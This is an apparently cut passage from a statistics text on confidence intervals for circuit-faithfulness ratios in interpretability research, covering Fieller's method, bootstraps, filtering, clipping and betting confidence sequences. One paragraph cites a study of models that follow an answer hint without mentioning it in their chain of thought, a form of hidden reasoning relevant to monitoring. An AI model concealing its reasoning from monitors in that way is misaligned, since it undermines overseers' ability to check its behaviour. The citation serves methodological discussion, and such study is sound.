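If the data are jointly normal, the penalised interval's coverage approaches 95% faster than that of other bounded methods as the sample grows, but the impossibility theorem still applies. In simulations with 20 independent normal pairs and a true ratio of 1, the penalised interval had 96% coverage when 40% of Fieller sets were unbounded, compared with 91% for the delta method. When 80% were unbounded, coverage fell to about 84% for both methods. Case C is towards the 80% end of this range, so there is little reason to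 trust its interval.

Another drawback is that the penalty keeps the sign that mean(Y) has in the sample. In case D, the penalised interval runs from 1.59 to 15.6 and so excludes every negative ratio, although μY could realistically be negative given the data. This may be acceptable if other evidence shows that the model can do the task. Without such evidence, the interval is bounded because of an assumption that the data from the prompts do not support.

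### Franz's comparison of methods

Franz collected studies from psychology and neuroscience that report ratios and found that none used Fieller's method. Most used what he calls the index method, which is a mean of ratios with an ordinary standard error.

In one published data set, the ratio's denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's interval had an upper end of 498, while every alternative that Franz calculated had an upper end below 10. For another ratio from the same study, all the methods gave similar results.

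He then simulated normal data with 20 and 500 pairs. Fieller's method had close to 95% coverage throughout. The delta method and a standard bootstrap did well when the denominator was clearly significant, but the zero-variance shortcut could fail even then. The index method's coverage got worse over part of the range when the sample grew.

This happens because the two estimands differ. In Qiao and colleagues' example, the mean of ratios is about 1.05 although the ratio of means is 1. If X varies as much as Y in that example, the index interval with 20 prompts is wide enough to include 1 in roughly 90% of samples. With 500 prompts it narrows around 1.05 and includes 1 in only about 10%. Franz also tried trimming the most extreme ratios, which made the estimates steadier but did not remove the bias.

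This result counts against the index method only for researchers who want the ratio of means. Others may want the average per-prompt ratio, although its expected value does not exist for normal data. According to Franz, the index method is justified when Y stays well away from zero and the scatter of X around r × Y grows in proportion to Y. Circuits probably do not meet this condition, since the relative errors in Wu and colleagues' measurements were largest on the weakest prompts.

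### Testing a threshold without dividing

Researchers often want to know whether a circuit clears a threshold, and one of Fieller's tests is enough for that. If μY is positive, faithfulness is at least 0.8 exactly when μX − 0.8 × μY is at least zero. The researcher calculates X − 0.8 × Y on every prompt and checks whether the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, which is a one-sided test at the 5% level. With an empty-circuit baseline B, the researcher averages X − 0.8 × Y − 0.2 × B instead.

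In case A, the estimated faithfulness is 0.8, but the data do not establish the claim because the average of X − 0.8 × Y is zero. A threshold of 0.7 passes because the corresponding average is 3.0 standard errors above zero, while 0.75 fails at 1.5. The highest threshold that passes is about 0.745. Testing several thresholds requires no correction for multiple comparisons, because a false claim can occur only if the test wrongly rejects the true ratio, which happens in at most 5% of samples. For Hanna and colleagues' threshold of 0.85, the average is 1.5 standard errors below zero, so we cannot tell from these prompts whether the circuit passes or fails.

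The test still works when the ratio cannot be estimated reliably. In case D, the average of X − 0.8 × Y is 0.76 logits, or 5.7 standard errors above zero, so the circuit's average logit difference clearly exceeds 80% of the model's. To restate this as a claim about the ratio, the researcher must also show that μY is positive, since dividing by a negative number would reverse the inequality. The t-ratio for μY is only 1.5, so the data support the claim in logits but not the claim that faithfulness is at least 0.8.

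Even without the division, a test needs many more prompts when the mean denominator, μY, is small. Suppose the true faithfulness is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.8. With case A's μY of 4, the margin is 0.2 logits, and a one-sided test needs about 270 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it. With case B's μY of 0.5, the margin is 0.025 logits, and the same test needs about 17,400 prompts.

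## Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates sampling variation by simulation. The researcher treats the sample of prompts as a stand-in for the population, draws new samples from it, and recomputes the ratio on each one. The delta and Fieller methods instead need a formula for the standard error, and their usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the averages are roughly normal.

### Resampling whole prompts

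Suppose we have stored the circuit's logit difference X and the full model's logit difference Y for each of n prompts. The paired bootstrap then has four steps:

1. Draw n prompts at random from the sample, with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average X over the drawn prompts, average Y over the same prompts, and divide.
3. Repeat the first two steps a few thousand times.
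4. Build the interval from the resulting ratios, in the simplest version by taking their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

In the earlier five-prompt example, one resample might contain prompts 1, 2 and 4 once each and prompt 5 twice. The X values then sum to 10.2 and the Y values to 11.2, so the resampled ratio is 0.911, compared with 0.851 in the original sample.

Each draw takes a prompt's X and Y together, because drawing them separately would remove their covariance. In case A, separate draws would widen the interval from 0.735–0.866 to about 0.68–0.93. *Methods for analyzing cost effectiveness data from cluster randomized trials* similarly says that a patient's costs and health effects "must be selected together". *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of language models' internal states, also uses the same draws for both systems in a comparison.

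*Compared to What?* (2026) gives a good reason for bootstrapping some language-model metrics: they produce a single value per dataset, so there are no per-sample values to test directly. The ratio of means is this kind of metric.

Bootstrap resampling requires no new forward passes (runs of the model on a prompt), because a prompt's scores are the same in every sample. A baseline-subtracted ratio requires storing only a third score per prompt. This only works if the circuit and the replacement values are fixed. To include uncertainty in the averages used for mean ablation, we would have to recompute those averages and rerun the model for every resample. Including uncertainty from the circuit search would take even more compute.

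An interval computed from stored scores accounts only for variation from the choice of prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states equivalent limits for its bootstrap, which keeps all models' answers to a prompt together. This bootstrap treats prompts as independent and leaves out variation between training runs and errors by the judge. If prompts share templates, the researcher may need to resample templates instead.

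### What each interval corrects

The percentile interval needs no correction terms and can be asymmetric. When the denominator has the same sign in every resample, the percentile interval approximates the Fieller interval rather than the delta interval. Suppose the resampled average of Y is always positive. The resampled ratio is then below r exactly when the resampled average of X − r × Y is below zero. With normal averages, this happens in 2.5% of resamples if the original average of X − r × Y is 1.96 standard errors above zero, which is also the condition for the lower end of the Fieller interval. The upper ends match for the same reason.

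The percentile interval's main weakness in small samples is that it is too narrow. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that, for symmetric data, it amounts to using the normal multiplier instead of the t multiplier, and a standard deviation that is slightly too small. By this calculation, a percentile interval would be about 16% too narrow with 11 prompts, but only about 2% too narrow with 100.

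The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval uses the same resampled ratios but reads off different percentiles. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, gives the adjustment as

adjusted percentile = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a × (z₀ + z)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper. The bias correction z₀ depends on the share of resampled ratios below the original estimate R̂, and is zero if that share is half. If 55% are below R̂ and the acceleration a is zero, the interval uses the 4.4th and 98.6th percentiles. The acceleration corrects for skewness, and for a ratio of means it is approximately the skewness of the residuals, X − R̂ × Y, divided by 6√n. With 100 prompts, a skewness of 3 and no bias correction, the acceleration is 0.05 and the percentiles are the 3.7th and 98.5th.

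The studentised interval, or bootstrap-t, corrects the multiplier. For each resample, the researcher computes the resampled ratio's distance from R̂ and divides it by that resample's own delta-method standard error. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these t-values, q₁ and q₂, replace −1.96 and 1.96:

R̂ − q₂ × SE to R̂ − q₁ × SE

SE is the standard error from the original sample. The method therefore needs a standard error formula, which can be hard to find for complicated statistics but is available for a ratio of means.

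In theory, both BCa and studentised intervals approach their nominal coverage faster than simpler intervals as the sample grows. Owen compared the two in small samples, using averages of 2 to 20 observations. BCa intervals were shorter, but their coverage was often far too low. Studentised intervals came much closer to nominal coverage but were long, and occasionally infinite. One reason for their length is that a resample can miss the most extreme observations, which makes its standard deviation very small and its t-value very large. Owen's remedy gives every observation a random positive weight, so that none drops out completely. These results are for averages, but a ratio of means behaves like an average of its residuals when the denominator is large relative to its standard error, so the same trade-off between length and coverage probably applies.

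### Evidence from cost-effectiveness ratios

Health economists use a very similar ratio, the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which divides the difference in average cost between two treatments by the difference in average health effect. Its denominator is often small because many new treatments are only slightly better than old ones.

Polsky, Glick and colleagues (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Cost–Effectiveness Ratios*, compared four methods on simulated trials that varied in the distribution of costs, the mortality rates, and the correlation between costs and effects. The bootstrap and Fieller's method had more accurate coverage than the delta method or a "box" method. The delta interval's upper end tended to be too low, which is consistent with percentile and Fieller intervals both extending further upwards than the delta interval when the denominator is weak.

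In *Uncertainty of Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios*, Severens, De Boo and Konst (1999) simulated 10,000 trials from the data of a real trial and compared Fieller's method with three bootstrap intervals. The four methods gave similar results when the difference in health effect was significant, but all were unsatisfactory when it was close to zero. Fieller's method was probably unsatisfactory there because it gave unbounded sets that are of little use to a decision-maker, not because its coverage was poor.

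Franz recommends a denominator t-ratio of at least 3 for BCa intervals, as for the delta method, and found that percentile intervals performed similarly. With fewer than 15 pairs, every bootstrap method had slightly low coverage. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) proves that the percentile bootstrap remains valid when the denominator's true mean shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, provided the mean shrinks slowly enough for the t-ratio to keep growing. In its simulations, the percentile bootstrap had better coverage than the delta method when the denominator was small.

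### When the resampled denominator changes sign

The resampled averages of Y have a standard deviation of about one standard error around mean(Y). Under a normal approximation, the share below zero depends only on the denominator t-ratio. The table shows this share and the resulting percentile intervals for the four cases used for Fieller's method.

| Case | Denominator t-ratio | Resamples with a negative denominator | Percentile interval | Fieller set |
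|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Practically none | 0.735 to 0.866 | 0.735 to 0.866 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.05 to 1.67 | 0.04 to 1.72 |
| C | 1.5 | 6.7% | −1.96 to 3.66 | Every number |
| D | 1.5 | 6.7% | −16.0 to 23.6 | Below −7.56 or above 1.76 |

In case B, the few sign changes have little effect, and the percentile interval is much closer to the Fieller interval than the delta interval (0.28 to 1.32) is. In case C, about 40% of the ratios outside the percentile interval come from resamples with a negative denominator. The interval looks wide but ordinary, even though the data cannot rule out any value of the ratio.

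Case D shows the problem most clearly. The circuit's average logit difference is 1.0 and the full model's is 0.3. A resample with averages of 0.8 and 0.01 has a ratio of 80, while one with averages of 0.8 and −0.01 has a ratio of −80. The two resamples are almost identical, but sorting puts their ratios at opposite ends of the list. With a positive numerator, the ratio grows without bound as the denominator falls toward zero, then becomes large and negative once the denominator drops below zero.

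The percentile interval cuts off both ends of the sorted list of resampled ratios, which here contain the resamples with denominators closest to zero. It keeps everything in between, including the values from −7.56 to 1.76, where only about 5% of the resampled ratios lie. It therefore includes faithfulness scores of 0, 0.8 and 1, all of which Fieller's test rejects, and excludes 30, which the test accepts. Adding resamples does not help, because it only estimates the same misleading endpoints more precisely. BCa does not help either, because it uses different percentiles of the same list.

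One remedy is to sort the resamples differently. *Problems with interval estimates of the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio* (1999) describes a reordered percentile bootstrap as a partial solution. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* applies an angle-based bootstrap to a trial of implanted heart devices. Each resample is a point plotted by its differences in effect and cost, and the point's angle changes smoothly when the effect passes through zero. For one group of patients, the method gave a 95% set with two unbounded pieces, below −$692 and above $34,706, similar to the Fieller set in case D.

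The studentised interval also remains bounded, because it is the estimate plus or minus finite multiples of one standard error. Von Luxburg and Franz object for this reason to a method that Choquet, L'Ecuyer and Léger proposed in 1999, which bootstraps Fieller's test statistic but then uses the resulting multipliers in an ordinary interval around the ratio. With normal averages the multipliers are close to ±1.96, so the result is essentially the delta interval, with the same poor coverage when the denominator is weak. According to Guillot, the method's coverage did not match the nominal level in its inventors' simulations.

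### Bootstrapping the test

Hwang (1995), in *Fieller's Problems and Resampling Techniques*, avoids the problem by never dividing the resampled averages. In the resampling, the original sample plays the part of the population, so the "true" ratio is R̂. For each resample, the researcher computes

T* = (mean(X*) − R̂ × mean(Y*)) / (standard error of that difference)

where the asterisks mark resampled values. A denominator near zero does no harm here, because mean(Y*) appears only in the numerator. The 95th percentile of the absolute values of T* then replaces 1.96 in Fieller's quadratic inequality.

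Suppose this percentile is 2.1 in case B because the scores are not quite normal. The set then runs from −0.11 to 1.95 instead of 0.04 to 1.72, so it now includes zero. If the percentile exceeded the denominator t-ratio of 2.5, the set would be unbounded. In cases C and D, the set is correctly unbounded with any multiplier near 1.96.

Using absolute values makes the test symmetric. Separate multipliers for the two tails would allow for skewness, but von Luxburg and Franz advise against them because these can produce sets that are unbounded on one side only. Such a set implies knowledge of the denominator's sign that the data do not provide. In their simulations, such sets occurred about 20 times in 1,000.

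Hwang proved that the method approaches its nominal coverage faster than Fieller's when the data are not normal. Franz therefore prefers it for skewed data, but in the same year von Luxburg and Franz recommended Fieller's method over any bootstrap unless the tails are extremely heavy. In their simulations, including the skewed ones, the coverage of Hwang's intervals tended to be slightly too low and that of Fieller's slightly too high. The theoretical advantage therefore seems small at ordinary sample sizes. Computing both is still worthwhile because a large disagreement would indicate that the normal approximation is poor.

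When X and Y had infinite variance, Hwang's method failed as badly as Fieller's. A third method kept coverage above 70%, against a nominal 90%. It uses subsamples to build a separate bootstrap interval for each average, then combines the two intervals with the rectangle construction. Logit differences are unlikely to have tails that heavy, but per-prompt ratios often do.

### Why resampling cannot rescue a mean of ratios

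If the population mean of the per-prompt ratios does not exist, a bootstrap interval for it has no estimand. The software will still return a finite interval as long as no Y is exactly zero, because every resample then has a finite average. The interval's apparent precision depends on which extreme ratios happen to be in the sample.

Suppose 999 of 1,000 prompts have ratios with mean 0.85 and standard deviation 0.5, and the last has a ratio of 200. That prompt is omitted from 37% of resamples and appears once in 37%, twice in 18%, and three or more times in 8%. Each appearance raises the mean by 0.2, so the resampled means cluster around 0.85, 1.05, 1.25 and so on. The percentile interval runs from about 0.83 to 1.47. Without the extreme prompt, it would run from 0.82 to 0.88. If that prompt's ratio were −200, the interval would run from about 0.23 to 0.87.

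A larger sample does not remove the dependence on extreme values, because it tends to contain larger extremes. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that when the data are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite, the bootstrap distribution of the mean remains random however large the sample becomes. Two researchers with very large samples from the same population could therefore still get quite different intervals. Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, showed that a small number of extreme values determine the bootstrap distribution in these cases. Resampling the median or the ratio of means is much safer.

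### The number of resamples is not a sample size

The standard deviation of the resampled ratios is already an estimate of the standard error, so dividing it by the square root of the number of resamples is a mistake. In case A, the standard deviation is 0.033. With 10,000 resamples, the division would give 0.00033 and an interval from 0.799 to 0.801. Adding resamples could make this interval as narrow as desired, even though the data would still be the same 100 prompts.

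The divided figure measures Monte Carlo error, meaning how precisely the simulation determines the average of the resampled ratios. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) states that its 10,000 resamples affect only the precision of the percentiles, and that the sample size remains the number of evaluated examples. In case A, each end of the percentile interval has a Monte Carlo standard error of about 0.002 with 2,000 resamples and about 0.001 with 10,000.

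A formula with this division appears in Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, an entry in a circuit-finding competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The entry uses the bootstrap to decide which edges are eligible for a circuit. An edge's importance score can be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, and for GPT-2 small on IOI this happened to 9.1% of edges across ten samples. To filter out such edges, Nikankin and colleagues resample the training data τ times, compute each edge's score on every resample, and construct what they call "a two-sided confidence interval":

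μ ± z × σ / √τ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's τ scores, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. An edge is kept if its whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold.

An edge's score is an average over prompts, so μ approaches the score on the original training data as τ grows. The interval therefore measures how precisely the resamples estimate a number that the researcher could compute directly from that data. It does not measure how much the score would change with new training prompts, which would require a margin of z × σ.

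With the ten resamples used in the entry, the margin is only 0.62σ. If the threshold were zero and the scores roughly normal, an edge with a true score of zero would pass the filter more than half the time, instead of 5% of the time. The filter also becomes less strict with more resamples. Nikankin and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15, which correspond to margins of 0.88σ, 0.62σ and 0.51σ.

The filter can still be useful as a heuristic. On the validation data, it improved the benchmark's metric for high performance in all six combinations of model and task (e.g. from 2.93 to 3.19 for GPT-2 small on IOI), but worsened the metric for closeness to the full model in four of them. These comparisons are a better guide to the filter's value than its nominal 95% level. The intervals apply to the scores of individual edges during the search, not to the faithfulness of the finished circuit.

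## Filtering, clipping and intervals that allow repeated checking

Researchers often reduce the influence of extreme per-prompt ratios on the reported score. They may drop prompts with a small Y, keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, clip each ratio to the range from 0 to 1, or report the median instead of the mean. Some report the gap X − Y instead of a ratio. These methods usually make the estimate less variable, but each one changes the estimand.

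The table applies them to three small data sets. The first is the earlier set of five prompts, in which the fifth has X = 0.6 and Y = 0.1. The second is the same except that the fifth prompt's Y is −0.1. In the third, Y is constant and positive, and the circuit scores 1.4 on half the prompts and 0.4 on the rest.

| Quantity | Five prompts | Fifth Y changed to −0.1 | Half 1.4, half 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
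| Mean of ratios, all prompts | 1.86 | −0.54 | 0.9 |
| Mean of ratios, Y at least 0.2 in size | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.9 |
| Mean of ratios, correct answers only | 1.86 | 0.825 | 0.9 |
| Mean of clipped ratios | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.7 |
| Median ratio | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mean of X − Y | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.1 × Y |
| Ratio of means | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.9 |

Between the first two data sets, the model's logit difference on one prompt changes by 0.2 and the circuit's scores do not change. The ratio of means and the average gap hardly change. The clipped average falls by 0.2 because the fifth ratio goes from 6 to −6, and clipping turns these values into 1 and 0.

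### Dropping prompts with a small denominator

If a researcher keeps only prompts on which Y is at least c in size, the estimand is the average ratio over that part of the population. This is a reasonable target, but it depends on c. With the five prompts, the average is 1.86 when c is 0.05 and 0.825 when c is 0.2.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) uses such a filter in an activation-patching test. On one task it generated 256 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and kept 229, so the score describes about nine tenths of the pairs. The filter depends only on the clean and corrupted runs, whereas a rule that dropped extreme ratios would also depend on the patched run and so select pairs partly on the circuit's performance.

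Other papers guard only against division by zero. The code in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* replaces a denominator of exactly zero with 1, so the prompt enters the average as a raw logit difference instead of a ratio. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read values from bar charts, leaves its ratios unclipped and reports that no denominator had an absolute value below one millionth.

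### A cut-off of one millionth

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) use the same figure as a filter. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, and it is "faithful" here if the answer depends on it. To test for faithfulness, they corrupt one step, remove all later steps, and measure how much the model's preference for the correct answer falls.

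They measure the preference by a margin m, the highest logit of any correct token minus the highest logit of any other token. They divide it by a constant S, which is the typical standard deviation of the model's logits across its vocabulary, to get a standardised logit difference, LD = m / S. The final metric is

NLDD = 100 × (LD clean − LD corrupt) / |LD clean|

Both LD terms contain the same S, so it cancels:

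NLDD = 100 × (m clean − m corrupt) / |m clean|

Ye and colleagues introduce S to make models comparable, but it does not affect any individual score. When the clean margin is positive, NLDD is 100% minus the percentage of the margin that remains after the corruption. The reported averages are therefore means of per-prompt ratios.

S can affect only the filter, which excludes samples whose clean LD is below one millionth in size. Even if S were 10, that threshold would be a margin of 0.00001 logits. The models ran in bfloat16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 numbers are spaced 0.125 apart, so two different logits in that range differ by at least 0.125. Unless the leading logits are themselves tiny, the filter removes only exact ties. It would keep a sample with a margin of 0.125, for which a fall of 10 logits gives an NLDD of 8,000%.

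A cut-off this low would do little even with exact arithmetic. Under the earlier assumptions for IOI (normally distributed logit differences, and X about 0.5 in size wherever Y is near zero), a cut-off of one millionth would remove one prompt in 37 million. The remaining ratios would have a finite mean, unlike the unfiltered ones, but their standard deviation would be about 80, so estimating the mean with a standard error of 0.01 would take more than 60 million prompts. A cut-off of 0.5 logits would remove 1.5% of the prompts, and small values of Y would no longer produce ratios much above 1.

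Ye and colleagues report 95% BCa intervals from 10,000 resamples, with 100 problems per task. The table shows results for two of the three models on logic puzzles about invented creatures (PrOntoQA) and school arithmetic problems (GSM8K).

| Model | Task | NLDD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Logic | 84.25 | 82.00 to 85.73 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Arithmetic | 96.09 | 72.20 to 118.70 |
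| Llama-3.1-8B | Logic | 20.63 | 18.46 to 23.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 96.66 | 69.39 to 122.27 |

The arithmetic intervals are more than eleven times as wide as the logic ones. If each resample drew 100 independent scores, Llama's arithmetic scores had a standard deviation of about 135 percentage points. One possible cause is small clean margins. The BCa adjustment does not show whether a few problems with small clean margins dominate the average, but a list of the margins could.

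The intervals also conflict with the paper's main results. On a third task, matching brackets, the main table gives an NLDD of 3.0 for Llama and 9.5 for DeepSeek. The appendix gives 0.61 (interval −0.19 to 2.06) for Llama and 7.99 (5.85 to 9.41) for DeepSeek. Both main-table figures lie outside the corresponding intervals, so the two tables probably average over different samples.

### Keeping only correct answers

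Ye and colleagues also restrict their scores to samples with correct final answers, to separate reasoning quality from task failure. On IOI, this filter would keep exactly the prompts with a positive Y. It removes negative denominators but leaves small positive ones, so the mean of ratios stays unstable. If X is about 0.5 wherever Y is near zero, the filter changes the mean from undefined to infinite, because it removes the large negative ratios and keeps the large positive ones.

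Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive how much the filter changes an average. Let A be the score on a prompt, and let C be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Then

average over correct answers − average over all = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Like the earlier covariance identity, this follows from the rule for the average of a product. It holds for any score with a finite average. The filter makes no difference if the score is unrelated to correctness or if the model is always right.

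Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic tasks by changing an intermediate value and checking whether the model's answer changed to the new correct one. GLM-5.3 solved 51.5% of 1,000 original tasks. It passed the check on 50.7% of all tasks but on 58.1% of those it had solved, a gap of 7.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). Its pass rate on the tasks it had got wrong was therefore about 43%. Three other models with imperfect accuracy also had positive gaps, though the intervals for two of them included zero. Pan and Pan counted missing or unreadable answers as failures, which made the gaps larger. They recommend using all prompts whenever the score can be measured on all of them.

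*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tests whether models follow a hint about the answer without mentioning it in their reasoning. It reasonably keeps only questions that the model answers correctly, since a model may follow a hint simply because it cannot solve the question. It also reports unfiltered results for one model, which are consistent with this explanation.

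For circuits, though, the filter can remove the prompts on which the explanation fails. Like the hand-built IOI circuit, the three automatically discovered circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested reproduced only a minority of GPT-2 small's errors under mean ablation (11.4% to 41.7%). A score computed only on correct answers supports a claim about how the model succeeds at the task but provides little evidence about how it fails.

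### Medians, rankings and raw gaps

The median always exists, and its interval needs no assumption about extreme values. With 100 independent prompts, a researcher can sort the ratios and use the 40th and 61st as the interval's endpoints. This interval contains the population median in at least 96% of samples, whatever the distribution, because each ratio has at least a 50% chance of being at or below the median and at least a 50% chance of being at or above it.

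The median can still be uninformative. For the circuit that scores 1.4 and 0.4 equally often, every value from 0.4 to 1.4 is a median, and the confidence interval will nearly always cover that whole range, however many prompts the researcher adds. The wide interval does at least show that the scores are split.

Another option is to replace the ratio with a yes-or-no outcome for each example. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) studies models that predict whether two texts have the same author. Its main figures show how often the patched model still ranks a text by the same author above one by a different author, counting only the cases that the unpatched model ranks correctly. The paper uses this measure there instead of the usual recovery percentage because of near-zero denominators. For IOI, the equivalent would be the share of prompts on which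 X is positive. A circuit could score 100% on this measure while recovering only a hundredth of the logit difference on every prompt.

The gap X − Y needs no division, so an ordinary standard error works. In case A, where X averages 3.2 and Y averages 4, the mean gap is −0.8 logits, with a 95% interval from −1.08 to −0.52. In case B, where the averages are 0.4 and 0.5, the mean gap is −0.1 logits, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.18. These two intervals are equally wide, while the delta interval for the ratio was eight times as wide in case B as in case A. The gap is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the average of Y, because a shortfall of 0.38 logits would be a tenth of the model's behaviour in case A and three quarters of it in case B.

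### Clipped recovery and the Hoeffding interval

Clipping a score to a known range permits confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage at any sample size. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) builds a general method on this property. The researcher first declares a population of prompts, a population of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The estimand is the average score over both populations.

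For activation patching, the score starts as the gain in logit difference from restoring the chosen heads, divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Asiaee sets values of this ratio below 0 to 0 and above 1 to 1, which gives the clipped recovery, and then averages over prompts.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest interval for such an average. For n independent scores and an error rate δ, the interval is the average plus or minus

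√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For 2,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.030. The only property of the scores that the formula uses is their range, so the half-width is the same for a circuit that scores 0.97 on every prompt and for one that scores 0 on half of them and 1 on the other half. The formula does not assume a normal distribution or a large sample.

### Checking as the data come in

The Hoeffding interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. But a researcher may check the result after 100 prompts, again after 500, and stop once it looks conclusive. Each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. With ordinary 95% intervals for a normal average, the chance that at least one misses is about 14% after five equally spaced checks and 19% after ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

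A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives one interval for every sample size, and the probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 95%, so the researcher can check the results at any time and stop for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) developed such sequences for online experiments, where results arrive one visitor at a time. The intervals narrow at nearly the usual rate of 1/√n.

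Asiaee's basic sequence divides the 5% error rate among all possible sample sizes. The interval at sample size n gets an error rate of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The error probability δₙ is 3.04% for the first prompt, 0.76% for the second and 0.34% for the third, and the values for all n sum to exactly 5%. Putting δₙ into Hoeffding's formula gives a half-width of 0.070 at 2,000 prompts. A researcher would need about 12,500 prompts to match the fixed-sample interval's half-width of 0.030.

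### Betting against a candidate value

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, found a much less wasteful construction. Take a candidate value for the true average, say 0.90, and imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against it. After each prompt, the money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (score − 0.90)

The gambler chooses λ before seeing the score, with a positive λ to bet that the scores average more than 0.90 or a negative λ to bet that they average less. If the true average is 0.90, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality). Reaching 20 units at any time is therefore evidence against 0.90 at the 5% level. The confidence sequence consists of all candidate averages against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units.

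Suppose every prompt scores 0.972. Asiaee's betting rule keeps λ between −0.5 and 0.5. With the maximum bet against 0.90, each prompt multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.072 = 1.036, so the money passes 20 after 85 prompts. Against 0.95, the factor is only 1.011, so passing 20 takes 274 prompts.

Real scores vary, so the gambler loses some bets, and those losses slow the growth of the gambler's wealth. The gambler can bet more safely when scores vary less, so the method adapts to the variance without estimating it in advance. Asiaee's rule starts with λ = 0 and adjusts it after each prompt using past results.

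| Interval at n = 2,000, 95% level | Half-width | Valid under repeated checking |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, fixed sample size | 0.030 | No |
| Hoeffding, confidence sequence | 0.070 | Yes |
| Betting, confidence sequence | About 0.005 on the IOI circuits | Yes |

The betting result is not a constant like the other two. It is this small because the clipped IOI scores vary little.

### Results for GPT-2 small

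Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads on IOI using up to 2,000 prompts. The table shows how many prompts each circuit needed before the lower end of its interval passed 0.90 or 0.95. A dash means 2,000 prompts were not enough.

| Heads | Estimate | 0.90, Hoeffding | 0.90, betting | 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | – | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | – | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
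| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

No circuit reached 0.95 with the Hoeffding sequence. By the sequence's formula, the 13-head circuit would need about 25,000 prompts to reach 0.95 if its estimate stayed at 0.972.

These scores are not comparable with the original IOI circuit's 87%, which was measured by ablating everything outside the circuit. Here the restored heads receive activations from a clean run, which already include the effects of earlier heads. That may be why three heads are enough to score 0.964.

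Asiaee's coverage check used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, not GPT-2. The intervals estimated how often a simplified version of the network disagrees with the original under matching interventions. Each setting had 500 runs of up to 2,000 samples. In the hardest test, sampling stopped as soon as the interval, checked every ten samples, excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting sequence covered the true value in 96.6% of runs in that test, 99.8% under ordinary sampling and 100% under adaptive sampling. The Hoeffding sequence covered it in every run.

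Adaptive sampling lets the researcher look for failures by choosing some interventions more often than they occur in the declared population. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each score by the intervention's probability in the declared population divided by its actual sampling probability. The estimand stays the same, but the weights add noise. In one comparison, certifying a fidelity of 0.90 took a median of 1,217 samples with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with a sampler that adapted to past failures.

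The digit experiments also show how much a certificate depends on the declared interventions. One simplified network agreed with the original in 98.4% of tests when each hidden unit had a 10% chance of being swapped between inputs, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

### What clipping hides

The guarantee applies to the average clipped ratio, which is related to the ordinary mean of ratios (where that exists) by

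clipped average = mean of ratios + average amount below 0 − average amount above 1

For the circuit that scores 1.4 and 0.4 equally often, clipping at 1 removes an average excess of 0.2 and lowers the mean score from 0.9 to 0.7. With enough prompts, a betting confidence sequence for the clipped scores would narrow around 0.7 and exclude 0.9. That interval and one around 0.9 for the unclipped scores can both be correct, because they estimate different means.

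Clipping can also raise the score. If a circuit scores 1 on 95% of prompts and −3 on the rest, the mean of ratios is 0.80 but the clipped mean is 0.95. A researcher could correctly certify a clipped mean of at least 0.90 for this circuit, even though its unclipped mean is well below that.

Clipping hides overshooting. A circuit that scores 1.5 on every prompt has a clipped average of exactly 1, the same as a perfect circuit. Circuits do overshoot in practice. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, two automatically discovered IOI circuits had ratios of means of 1.167 and 1.486 under mean ablation. A clipped average near 1 therefore shows that the circuit rarely falls far short of the model, but not that it matches the model.

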